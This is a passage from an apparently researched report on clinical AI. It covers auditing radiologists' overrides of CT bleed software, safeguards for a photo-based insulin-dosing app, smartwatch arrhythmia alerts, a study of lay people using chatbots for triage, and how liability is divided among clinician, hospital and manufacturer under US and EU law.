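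The reviewer must not see the software's output or the original report, or she may repeat the same mistake. The hospital should mix the 20 overridden scans in with the others so that she can't guess which ones were overridden. She will also make errors, so a third radiologist should settle any disagreement between her reading and the original report. At six minutes a scan, the 170 scans take 17 hours, or about two shifts a month.

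Missed bleeds are harder to find because they are rarer. If six of South's 49 errors were missed bleeds, a sample of 150 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Three such monthly samples would raise the chance to 95%. Meanwhile, the hospital can look for patients who came back within a week and turned out to have a bleed. This takes much less work than re-reading scans but finds only the patients who return.

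Breaking overrides down by shift and by direction also helps. If radiologists override 3% of outputs by day and 0.5% at night, the hospital should sample more night scans. It should be cautious about ranking individual radiologists by override rate, because radiologists who know that a low rate looks careless can dismiss a few extra flags to raise their rate. Under Article 26, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Radiologists should also know what the logs record about them.

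### Reporting incidents and suspending the device

Incidents that involve AI output can look like ordinary human error. If a radiologist misses a bleed that the software didn't flag, she may report it as her own mistake, and the manufacturer never hears of it. The hospital's incident form should therefore have a field for whether an AI output was on the screen and what it showed. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, argued in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients and professionals need easy ways to raise concerns.

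The MDR places the main reporting duty on the manufacturer, which depends on hospitals for the facts. Member states must encourage clinicians and patients to report, and some countries, including Germany, require professional users to do so. In the US, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death, including through user error, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It reports serious injuries to the manufacturer. The Joint Commission and CHAI encourage hospitals to share AI safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them.

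Before anything goes wrong, the hospital should decide what would make it suspend the device. Suppose it sees 100 bleeds a month and the original CT software normally misses ten. A sensible rule might be to investigate whenever the software misses 17 or more. If the software's sensitivity is still 90%, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 2% of months, or once every four years. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the rule would trigger in about four months out of five. The count includes only bleeds that somebody found, so the hospital still needs the blinded sample to find those that both the software and the radiologist missed.

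Some events, such as results appearing on the wrong patient's scan, justify suspending the software without waiting for statistical evidence. Radiologists then have to work without it, which may be harder if relying on it has weakened their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that this might happen. An occasional planned day without the software would show whether the hospital could cope.

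### What a clinician should record

The log should automatically capture the output, the software version and the times. The radiologist only has to add what the log can't know, which is her reasoning. If she dismisses a flag, "disagree with AI" is of little use to anyone. A better note would be:

> The software marked a spot in the left temporal lobe. I checked it on every slice and on the scan from March. It is an old calcification and has not changed. There is no bleed.

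When she agrees with the software, the finding she made before opening its marks is usually enough. If the marks changed her mind, she should say so in a note such as "Not seen on first reading; found after opening the marks." Although this may feel like admitting a mistake, the log shows the change anyway, and a note that contradicted it would look far worse. Writing a reason for each of 20 overrides a month takes ten minutes at 30 seconds each, while doing so for all 1,000 scans would take more than eight hours and produce mostly copied text.

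These records can protect the clinician if a patient is harmed after she dismisses a flag, because the note shows that she looked at the marked spot and had a medical reason for her decision. Without the note, a court might see only that the software was right and she was wrong. The records can also count against her, for example if they show that she opened the marks four seconds after the scan or dismissed 30 flags in a row with the same pasted sentence. She should never rewrite a note after learning what happened to the patient, and should add a dated correction instead.

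The hospital faces legal risk too. If a blinded sample found errors in 5% of agreed reports and nobody acted, a lawyer for an injured patient would want to see that result. If managers decide it is safer not to measure errors, the hospital will go on harming patients it could have protected and will struggle to explain why it ignored a known risk. In the US, federal and state laws shield some safety reviews from disclosure in court, but generally not the patient's own record, so the hospital should take legal advice on where to keep each.

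Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for most disputes. In England, for example, an injured patient usually has three years to start a claim, counted from the injury or from when she learned of it, whichever is later. The hospital should keep the output as the radiologist saw it for as long as it keeps the scan, if data protection law allows.

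## When the patient acts on the output

In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist may catch a wrong dose suggestion before anyone gives the injection. At home, the patient who reads the insulin app's suggestion also injects the dose, usually within a few minutes and with a meal waiting, so any safeguard has to be built into the app or come from the patient.

### Why a patient has no deployer's duties

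The AI Act's definition of a deployer, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Under Article 2, deployers' obligations also don't apply to individuals using AI for purely personal purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendment changed neither provision.

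Excluding patients from the deployer's duties is sensible, because it would be absurd to fine a patient for failing to keep logs. But it leaves nobody to do the work a hospital would do as deployer, so the manufacturer has to build into the app any oversight measures that it could otherwise leave to a deployer.

| Task | CT software in a hospital | Insulin app at home |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the device suits the patient | The imaging lead compares local scans with the instructions | The app asks about age, pregnancy and type of insulin, and stops if the manufacturer hasn't tested it for that user |
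| Train the user | The hospital runs a session | The app sets practice meals before it suggests a dose |
| Notice a fall in accuracy | Someone reviews the logs | The manufacturer compares estimates with users' corrections, if they agree to share them |
| Stop a faulty version | The person on shift switches it off | The manufacturer turns off dose suggestions remotely |
| Report harm | The hospital tells the manufacturer | The app has a report button on the dose screen |

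The manufacturer also has to plan for misuse. The European Commission's text of Article 14 extends oversight to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, it is easy to predict that a user might photograph a plate after eating half of it, or use her own settings to work out her daughter's dose.

The exclusion's limits are less clear when people other than the patient are involved. The law firm Freshfields reads the definition as strictly limited to professional use. On that reading, a care agency whose nurse uses the app to dose a client is a deployer, while a husband who does the same for his wife is not. A clinic probably isn't using the app under its own authority if it only recommends it, but it probably is if it hands out the phones, enters each patient's settings and monitors the results.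 It would then owe the duties in Article 26.

### What EU device law requires for lay users

The MDR fills part of this gap because it protects users whether or not they are deployers. Annex I has a section on devices for lay persons, and the manufacturer must meet its requirements before sale.

The device must perform appropriately given lay people's skills and means, and the variation that can reasonably be expected in their technique and surroundings. The app must therefore perform appropriately on photos taken at an angle in a dim restaurant, with half the rice under the curry. A test on well-lit photos of separate foods would not be enough. Annex I also requires phone software to allow for the size and contrast of the screen and for the light and noise around the user.

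The manufacturer must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that users make errors in handling the device and, if applicable, in interpreting its results. One handling error could be entering a glucose reading in the wrong units. Some meters show a reading as 200 mg/dL and others show it as 11.1 mmol/L. A user who types 11.1 into an app that expects mg/dL would appear to have almost no glucose in her blood, so the app should detect the likely mistake and ask her to confirm the units.

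Where appropriate, the user must also be able to verify that the device will work at the time of use, and must get a warning if it fails to produce a valid result. The app could prompt her once a month to photograph a packaged food with a known carbohydrate content. This would reveal a damaged camera or a bad update, but not poor estimates for stews. If the app can't make out a meal, it should display "I can't estimate this meal" and no number.

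The instructions must be easy for a lay person to understand and apply, state how accurate the measurements are and explain when to consult a health professional. Some lower-risk devices don't need instructions, but the app probably would, because a wrong insulin dose can kill and that risk would put the app in class IIb or III.

### Where the US draws the line for consumer products

The US exemption for decision-support software covers only software for health professionals, so the insulin app doesn't qualify. CITI Program, which trains researchers and health staff, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

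Under the FDA policy *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, a consumer product can still avoid device regulation if the company intends it only for general wellness and it presents a low risk. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin or if its technology could be unsafe without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also excludes products whose outputs are meant for treatment decisions such as medication dosing.

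The same photo model could therefore fall on either side of the line:

| What the company offers | Wellness product? |
|---|---|
| A food log for managing weight | Yes |
| A calorie tracker for healthy eating, which "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes | Yes, if low risk |
| A carbohydrate estimate for working out insulin doses | No |
| A suggested insulin dose | No |

In *Digital Health Policy*, Boubker presents the policy as one of two January updates that relaxed the rules on wearables and AI tools. A wristband that estimates blood pressure, for example, can now be a wellness product if the company has validated its readings, but the updates did not relax the rules for the insulin app.

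Whether an app counts as a wellness product depends on the use its company intends, but users don't always keep to that use. Someone with type 1 diabetes can calculate an insulin dose from the carbohydrate figure in a weight-loss app, although the company never tested the app for that. The FDA cautions that being covered by its wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. It also expects the advertising and interface to match the stated purpose, so a weight-loss app advertised to people who inject insulin would lose its wellness status.

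Under the policy, a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or keep alerting her in order to manage a condition. These limits stop companies from selling an untested diagnostic device as a lifestyle product, but they also leave a user who has a worrying reading with a vague message that she may well ignore.

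### Eight units or eighteen

Suppose the insulin app uses this formula. The figures are illustrative, and nobody should use them to work out a real dose, because each patient's settings come from their own clinician.

Dose = carbohydrate ÷ 10 + (glucose − 120) ÷ 40

The user needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. Each additional unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, and her target is 120 mg/dL. If her meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and her glucose is 200 mg/dL, she needs 6 units for the meal and 2 to lower her glucose, for a total of 8.

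Now suppose the app reads the photo as 160 grams and suggests 16 + 2 = 18 units. The extra 10 units could lower her glucose by 10 × 40 = 400 mg/dL more than intended. Her glucose can't fall that far, because the intended dose would already bring it to 120. She would pass out well before it reached zero, and could die, unless she ate about another 100 grams of carbohydrate or got emergency treatment.

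An ordinary mistake about scale can produce an error of this size. A photo has no scale, so the app has to estimate how big the bowl is. If it overestimates each dimension by 39%, it will overestimate the volume by a factor of about 2.7, which turns 60 grams into 160.

Much smaller errors are dangerous too. With these settings, each gram the app adds by mistake lowers her glucose by another 4 mg/dL. Doctors generally treat a reading below 70 mg/dL as low and one below 54 as serious.

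| Carbohydrate the app reads (true figure 60 g) | Suggested dose | Glucose she would be heading for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 8 units | 120 |
| 70 g | 9 units | 80 |
| 80 g | 10 units | 40 |
| 160 g | 18 units | Below zero on paper; she would collapse first |

If a patient usually injects between 6 and 10 units of insulin at dinner, she would probably question a recommendation of 18. Someone who started insulin last week has no usual dose to compare it with. Neither would question 10 units, although that is enough to put the first patient in hospital. She might notice afterwards if she starts to shake or sweat or if a glucose monitor sounds an alarm, and she could then eat some sugar, but she could be asleep by then.

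### Four safeguards compared

The manufacturer could add a warning, ask the user to confirm the carbohydrate figure, cap the dose, or have the app give no advice in some situations.

| Safeguard | If the app reads 160 g | If the app reads 80 g | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: "Check this dose before injecting" | She may stop, but doesn't know what to check | Almost no help | It appears at every meal, so she stops reading it |
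| Confirming the carbohydrate figure | Good, if she can count carbohydrate | Weak | She may tap "yes" out of habit |
| No dose above 12 units | Blocks the dose | No help | It also blocks some genuinely large meals |
| Refusing to advise when the estimate is uncertain | Good, if the app can tell that it is uncertain | Depends on the same thing | She still has to inject something |

A warning is the weakest of the four.

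Confirmation works better if she enters her own estimate before the app shows its figure, for the same reason that the CT software hides its marks until the radiologist has read the scan. If she types 65 and the app has 160, the app can withhold the dose and prompt her to look again. This comparison won't catch the 80-gram reading, because people's estimates aren't precise enough. Brazeau and colleagues (2013) found that adults with type 1 diabetes misjudged the carbohydrate in their meals by about 15 grams on average. If the app flagged every gap of that size, it would interrupt her constantly.

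The app has to block any dose above the cap, not just reduce it to the cap. If it cut 18 units to 12 and suggested that instead, she would still inject 4 units too many, enough to lower her glucose by an extra 160 mg/dL. The lower number would also look safer because the app had apparently checked it. Her clinician should set the cap, since 12 units is a very large dose for some people and an ordinary one for others.

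The app must withhold a dose in at least one case. If her glucose is already low, at 60, the formula still gives 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 units for the same meal. She needs sugar before insulin, so the app should tell her that and show no dose. In other cases where the app withholds a dose, it should still offer her a way to proceed. It could let her enter the carbohydrate from a packet or from her own count, and then do only the arithmetic.

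A sensible design would combine her own estimate, a personal limit and refusal. The 80-gram error would still get past all three, so the manufacturer has to make the app's estimate more accurate or design the app to make the safer error. Suppose the app can tell only that a meal contains between 60 and 80 grams of carbohydrate. If it calculates the dose for 80 grams and the meal contains 60, her blood glucose would fall towards 40 mg/dL, which is an emergency. If it calculates the dose for 60 grams and the meal contains 80, her glucose would rise towards 200 mg/dL, which she can correct a few hours later. The app should therefore calculate the dose for 60 grams and remind her to check her glucose.

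### Instructions for patients, carers and children

Many US health organisations aim for a reading level of about sixth grade, or age 11 to 12, in material for patients. Formulas for reading level mostly measure the length of words and sentences. "Take 18 units" would score as very easy, though it gives the reader no way to tell whether 18 is right. The manufacturer should also ask users to explain the instructions back in their own words, and to show what they would do with a wrong estimate. Part of the text for this app might read:

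> This app guesses the carbohydrate in your meal from a photo, and it can be badly wrong. Check the carbohydrate number before you inject. If it does not fit your meal, change it. If you are not sure, do not use the dose. If your glucose is below 70, do not inject. Have something sugary and check again after 15 minutes. If someone with low glucose passes out or cannot swallow, call an ambulance. Do not give them food or drink.

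A diabetes app could meet the MDR's requirement on when to seek help by telling the patient to call her diabetes team the same day if she vomits after injecting, or within the week if she has had two low readings since the last update. "Consult your doctor if you have concerns" would be a poor way to meet the requirement, because a patient who trusts the app has no concerns.

Carers also use these apps, and the person who gets the injection may be unable to object. Suppose a child needs one unit of insulin for every 20 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers his glucose by 100 mg/dL. He needs 3 units for a meal with 60 grams. If his father uses an app still set up for an adult, it suggests 6, even if its estimate from the photo is accurate and its arithmetic is correct. The extra 3 units could lower the boy's glucose by 300 mg/dL more than intended. To prevent this, the app should keep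 a separate profile for each person, show the name and age beside the dose, and apply a much lower dose limit for a child. A grandparent who takes over for a weekend also needs a short version of the instructions on the phone, because she won't have seen the practice meals.

### What happened with smartwatch alerts

The best-studied consumer example is probably the Apple Watch feature that notifies wearers of an irregular pulse. An irregular pulse may be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The FDA authorised the feature in 2018. Perez and colleagues (2019) enrolled 419,297 people with no known atrial fibrillation, and 2,161 of them (0.5%) received a notification over about four months.

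The researchers offered those people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patch showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of these 450. The notifications to the other 66% were not all false alarms, because the disorder comes and goes and people typically put the patch on about two weeks after the notification. When the watch sent another notification while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

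False reassurance is harder to judge because only people who got a notification were given a patch, so the study can't show how many cases the watch missed. The watch checks the pulse only from time to time, and according to its instructions, the lack of a notification doesn't rule out a problem. A wearer with palpitations may still take the lack of a notification as a reason not to call a doctor, just as an emergency doctor may assume that an unflagged scan is normal.

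The alerts also created work for clinics. Among notified participants who answered a survey, 57% had contacted a health professional outside the study. Wyatt and colleagues (2020) looked at 264 patients at the Mayo Clinic whose records mentioned an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. Doctors diagnosed a heart condition that called for action in 30 of them (11%). The visit may have been very worthwhile for those 30, but many of the others went to an appointment, and perhaps worried for days, unnecessarily.

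These results are fairly encouraging for the watch but provide little evidence about the insulin app. A notification from the watch sends the wearer to a doctor, who can catch an error before treatment starts, whereas the app's user treats herself without that check.

### People did worse than the chatbot they consulted

Other products leave the patient to describe the problem as well as act on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined having the symptoms at home. They had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they were considering.

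The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbot models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search and their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
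|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose actions about equally well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

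Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations, often because participants left out symptoms. Of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 opened with an incomplete message, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The larger loss came between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

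Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that the chatbot would have given them the other participant's advice on another try.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model would probably choose the right action more often, and it might ask better questions. But the models in the study could already identify the relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much. The participants were also acting, so real patients might do better or worse. Real patients can report what they feel without consulting a script, but they may be frightened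 or in pain.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues found cases where a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A company that tests its product only with simulated patients could therefore conclude that an unsafe product is safe.

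### General chatbots used as medical devices

About one in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to a 2024 survey that Bean and colleagues cite. A patient can photograph her dinner, give a general chatbot her glucose reading and ask how much insulin to take. The answer may be 8 units, but the chatbot doesn't have her settings or dose limit unless she supplies them, and it may not prompt her to do so.

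If the company doesn't offer its chatbot for medical purposes, it isn't subject to the MDR's rules for lay users or the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices, which include designing for foreseeable misuse. The insulin app's manufacturer has to plan for a father who forgets to change the profile. The chatbot's maker has no equivalent duty under these rules, even though it can foresee that people will ask about doses. The rules could apply if the company advertises its chatbot for interpreting blood tests or adjusting medicines, because the chatbot may then be a medical device.

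Clinicians can help now by asking patients whether they use a chatbot and what they typed into it. Participants in the Oxford study often omitted important symptoms, and a doctor who hears only the chatbot's conclusion will not find out which symptoms the patient left out.

### The right to decide and the burden of checking

People with diabetes choose their own insulin doses several times a day, and many have done so for decades. They know how their own bodies react to pizza or a bad night's sleep, which no designer knows. An app that overrules them, or gives no estimate for every third meal, takes away control they had. It may also lead them to guess or ask a general chatbot, either of which could be worse than using the app's imperfect estimate.

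There is a strong argument for letting patients make choices that depend on their own priorities. A woman who lives alone may prefer to keep her glucose a little high at night because she fears low glucose more than long-term damage. Her glucose app should let her set that target with her clinician, reject any suggestion and eat whatever she likes.

A patient's right to refuse a dose is a weak argument for relying on her to detect the model's mistakes, because having that right doesn't help her recognize them. Suppose the app badly misreads one meal photo in 1,000. A user who eats three meals a day would meet such an error about once a year, which is too rare for her to stay on guard. Across 50,000 users, the app would make 150 such errors a day. If users caught 90% of them, 15 people a day would still inject the wrong dose.

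Patients who can't count carbohydrate are the hardest case, because they have the most to gain from the app but are the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Many would download the app even if the manufacturer excluded them from the intended users. It would be better to teach them with the practice meals, start them on foods with a barcode and allow photo estimates only once they can tell a plate with 60 grams of carbohydrate from one with 160. Even experienced patients would miss the 80-gram error, so the manufacturer should not count the user's check as a safeguard against it.

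## Who is legally liable when harm follows

Suppose the CT software fails to flag a thin layer of blood. The radiologist sees no flag, reviews the scan in 90 seconds and reports it as clear. The patient goes home, collapses two days later and never walks unaided again.

He can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer, but he has to prove something different about each.

| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Likely defence |
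|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | She was less careful or skilful than a competent radiologist would have been | Competent radiologists often miss bleeds like this one |
| Hospital | Its radiologist was negligent, or it was careless in choosing, testing or staffing the software | It tested the software and gave her enough time |
| Manufacturer, under product liability | The software was defective | It performed as described, and the radiologist made the decision |
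| Manufacturer, in negligence | The company was careless in designing, testing or describing the software | It followed the device rules |

A patient who proves any of these must also prove that the mistake or defect caused his disability. Suppose prompt surgery would have prevented disability in 60 of every 100 patients like him. He would probably succeed, because he was more likely than not to be one of the 60. If the figure were only 40, an English court would normally award him nothing, while courts in some US states would compensate him for the lost chance. To win against the manufacturer, he may also have to show that a flag would have changed the radiologist's report, which should be easy if she dismisses only 2 of every 100 correct flags.

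### The radiologist

In US malpractice law, the patient has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses tell the court what that standard is. Missing a bleed doesn't prove negligence, because a radiologist who misses 8 bleeds in every 100 without the software may be as good as her colleagues. The patient's expert would have to persuade the jury that a competent radiologist would have seen this bleed or searched for longer than 90 seconds.

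The missing flag is only a weak defence for her, because the instructions said to search every slice before opening the marks and warned about thin bleeds.

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in health care and elsewhere. In one of these, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), heart-screening software reported a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed the output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves.

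A clinician can follow or reject an output that is right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | There is normally no injury to sue over | She is liable if a competent radiologist would have found the bleed |
| She rejected it | She is liable if she had no good reason to dismiss the flag | She corrected the error, so there is normally no injury to sue over |

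Liability for treatment decisions also depends on whether the AI's advice matched standard care, as Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in 2019. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient could be liable, because she departed from standard care. If she gives the usual dose instead, she is normally not liable, even if the high dose would have worked better. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

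This could change as more clinicians come to rely on AI. In *Malpractice in the machine age*, a review of AI in medical imaging, Chau, Spuur and colleagues (2026) see potential for negligence claims both when clinicians don't use validated systems and when they rely on poorly tested ones. The change will probably be slow, because many US courts protect doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of their profession. A radiologist who prefers to read scans without AI should therefore be protected for some time after most of her colleagues have adopted it.

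### What mock jurors decided

If a US malpractice claim reaches trial, a jury usually decides whether the physician was negligent. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer published an experiment on how 2,000 US adults judge physicians who receive AI advice. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged physicians who accepted standard advice less harshly than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

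The second result doesn't fit the legal theory well, because a doctor who gives standard care should have the lowest risk of liability. Jurors seem to treat the AI's advice as another standard that a reasonable doctor may follow.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a scenario much closer to the CT case. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682). Each participant read one of five versions of the story. The table shows how many of those who read about the brain bleed sided with the patient.

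| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% |

The radiologist fared much worse when she had disagreed with a correct AI. She fared only slightly better when the AI had made the same mistake, and the difference between 56.3% and 50.0% could be due to chance. The pattern was the same for lung cancer, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 63.5% did when the AI had also missed it, although error rates made less difference there.

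The error rates in the bleed story are almost the same as those of the invented CT software, for which half of the flags are wrong and about 1.2% of unflagged scans contain a bleed. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag would therefore want the jury to know how often flags are wrong. In the missed-bleed case, her lawyer would present the 1.2% figure, perhaps because jurors infer that a bleed is hard to see if such accurate software also missed it. The patient's lawyer could answer that the software misses 40% of thin bleeds and that the instructions warned the radiologist about them.

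These experiments can't predict a verdict, because the participants read a short scenario alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end before trial, though a lawyer who thinks a jury would punish a radiologist for dismissing an AI flag will advise the radiologist's insurer to offer a larger settlement. That gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful flags, which is safer for them legally but may lead to unnecessary treatment.

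### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many US radiologists are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the radiologist as its own and the patient reasonably believed this. Most patients never meet the person who reads their scan, so few would know that the radiologist is a contractor.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was careless. If it allowed two minutes per scan when the instructions required six, he can reasonably argue that any radiologist working there would have missed more bleeds. Skipping the local test would also count against the hospital, but he would have to show that the test would have exposed the weakness and that the hospital would have acted on it. A test with only six thin bleeds might well have missed the weakness.

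In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of the cases in Mello and Guha's review, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. This can matter because many states restrict malpractice claims, for example by requiring an expert's statement at the outset or capping damages.

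A contract between the hospital and the manufacturer can settle who ultimately pays. Mello and Guha suggest, for example, that the developer should pay for errors in the output and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. The missed bleed could count as either, because the software missed it and the radiologist then searched too quickly. The hospital should therefore negotiate a clause for cases in which both the software and the clinician make mistakes.

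### The manufacturer in US law

Product liability lets a patient claim compensation for a defective product, often without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. US courts have been reluctant to apply these rules to software because it isn't a tangible object. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design claims because it did not consider algorithms to be products and liability might conflict with the right to free speech.

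Even if the court accepts that the CT software is a product, one missed bleed won't prove a defect. The instructions disclose that the software misses one bleed in ten. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design flaw, because they had to show how and why the software failed. Most states also require plaintiffs to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed.

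The patient can avoid part of this problem by criticising the screen instead of the model. He can show that a blank space looks like an all-clear without knowing how a neural network processes pixels. He could propose displaying "Analysed, no flag. Misses 1 bleed in 10." as the safer design, and ask whether the manufacturer ever tested it. *Lowe v. Cerner* gives this approach some support. As Mello and Guha describe it, the court upheld the claim that a drug-management product's defective user interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

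The contract with the hospital may protect the manufacturer from a negligence claim. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software's developer, partly because its licence made the physicians responsible for the final decision. The developer also wasn't a "healthcare provider" under state law. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so a similar licence term may not protect a manufacturer everywhere. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, no clear framework has emerged in claims against AI developers.

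### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn a patient by adequately warning the physician. Most US states apply the rule to prescription drugs and devices. It makes sense for the CT software, because the patient may not know the software exists and couldn't act on a warning about thin bleeds.

If the manufacturer told the radiologist about the thin bleeds, the patient probably can't win by arguing that nobody told him. If it hid the problem or described it misleadingly, he can still sue, but he usually has to show that a proper warning would have changed what the radiologist did. That could be difficult if she admits she never opened the instructions. The rule doesn't bar a claim that the design itself was defective.

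A court would also have to decide who counts as the intermediary. The manufacturer may have sent a 60-page manual to the hospital's imaging lead and nothing to the radiologist. The manufacturer could argue that it was entitled to rely on the hospital to pass the warning on. But the imaging lead never saw the patient's scan, and the rule is based on the idea that a physician applies the warning to the patient she is treating.

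### When federal law blocks the claim

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. In 1976, Congress barred states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for medical devices, and courts treat an award of damages as a state requirement. How far this blocks a patient's claim against the manufacturer depends largely on how the FDA authorised the device.

| Route to market | What the FDA decided | Effect on state claims |
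|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | This device is reasonably safe and effective | Blocks most claims (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008) |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Most claims can go ahead (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996) |
| De novo classification | A new kind of device carries low or moderate risk, often subject to special controls | Unsettled; the special controls may block some claims |
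| No authorisation | Nothing about this product | This rule seldom blocks a claim |

Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, and the CT software probably would too. The manufacturer could argue that special controls for this type of software count as specific federal requirements, but the patient would have a good chance of defeating that argument. Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. He might claim that the software on sale differed from the version the FDA had approved.

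Pre-emption protects the manufacturer but not the radiologist or the hospital. A patient injured by a device with premarket approval may therefore be able to sue only those who used it, even if the manufacturer could have prevented the injury more easily.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Under both sets of rules, the patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new Directive makes clear that software is a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it through the cloud.

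The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but this was later corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules, which don't mention software, still govern older products. CT software that is substantially modified by a later update counts as a new product from the date of the update. The patient's lawyer therefore has to find out when the manufacturer released the version that missed the bleed.

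**Proving a defect.** A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and the needs of its intended users. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the Directive's example of a smoke alarm, they also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The patient can argue that the CT software is a kind of alarm for bleeds. However, people expect a smoke alarm to sound at nearly every fire, whereas the manufacturer discloses in the instructions that the software misses one bleed in ten.

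The patient's better arguments are probably that the missing flag looks like an all-clear, or that software sold for finding bleeds should find more than 60% of the thin ones. The manufacturer can't defeat these arguments by pointing to a warning, because under the Directive a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer might also argue that a flag is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product, but this looks weak because the Directive's examples of information are things like media files and e-books, and the patient is complaining about how the software works.

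**Getting the evidence.** Once the patient has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. He could ask for its test results on thin bleeds, its usability tests of the missing flag and any complaints from other hospitals. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as 4,000 rows of scores.

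**Presumptions.** The court has to presume that the software was defective in any of these situations, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

1. The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it should.
2. The software breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the harm.
4. The patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

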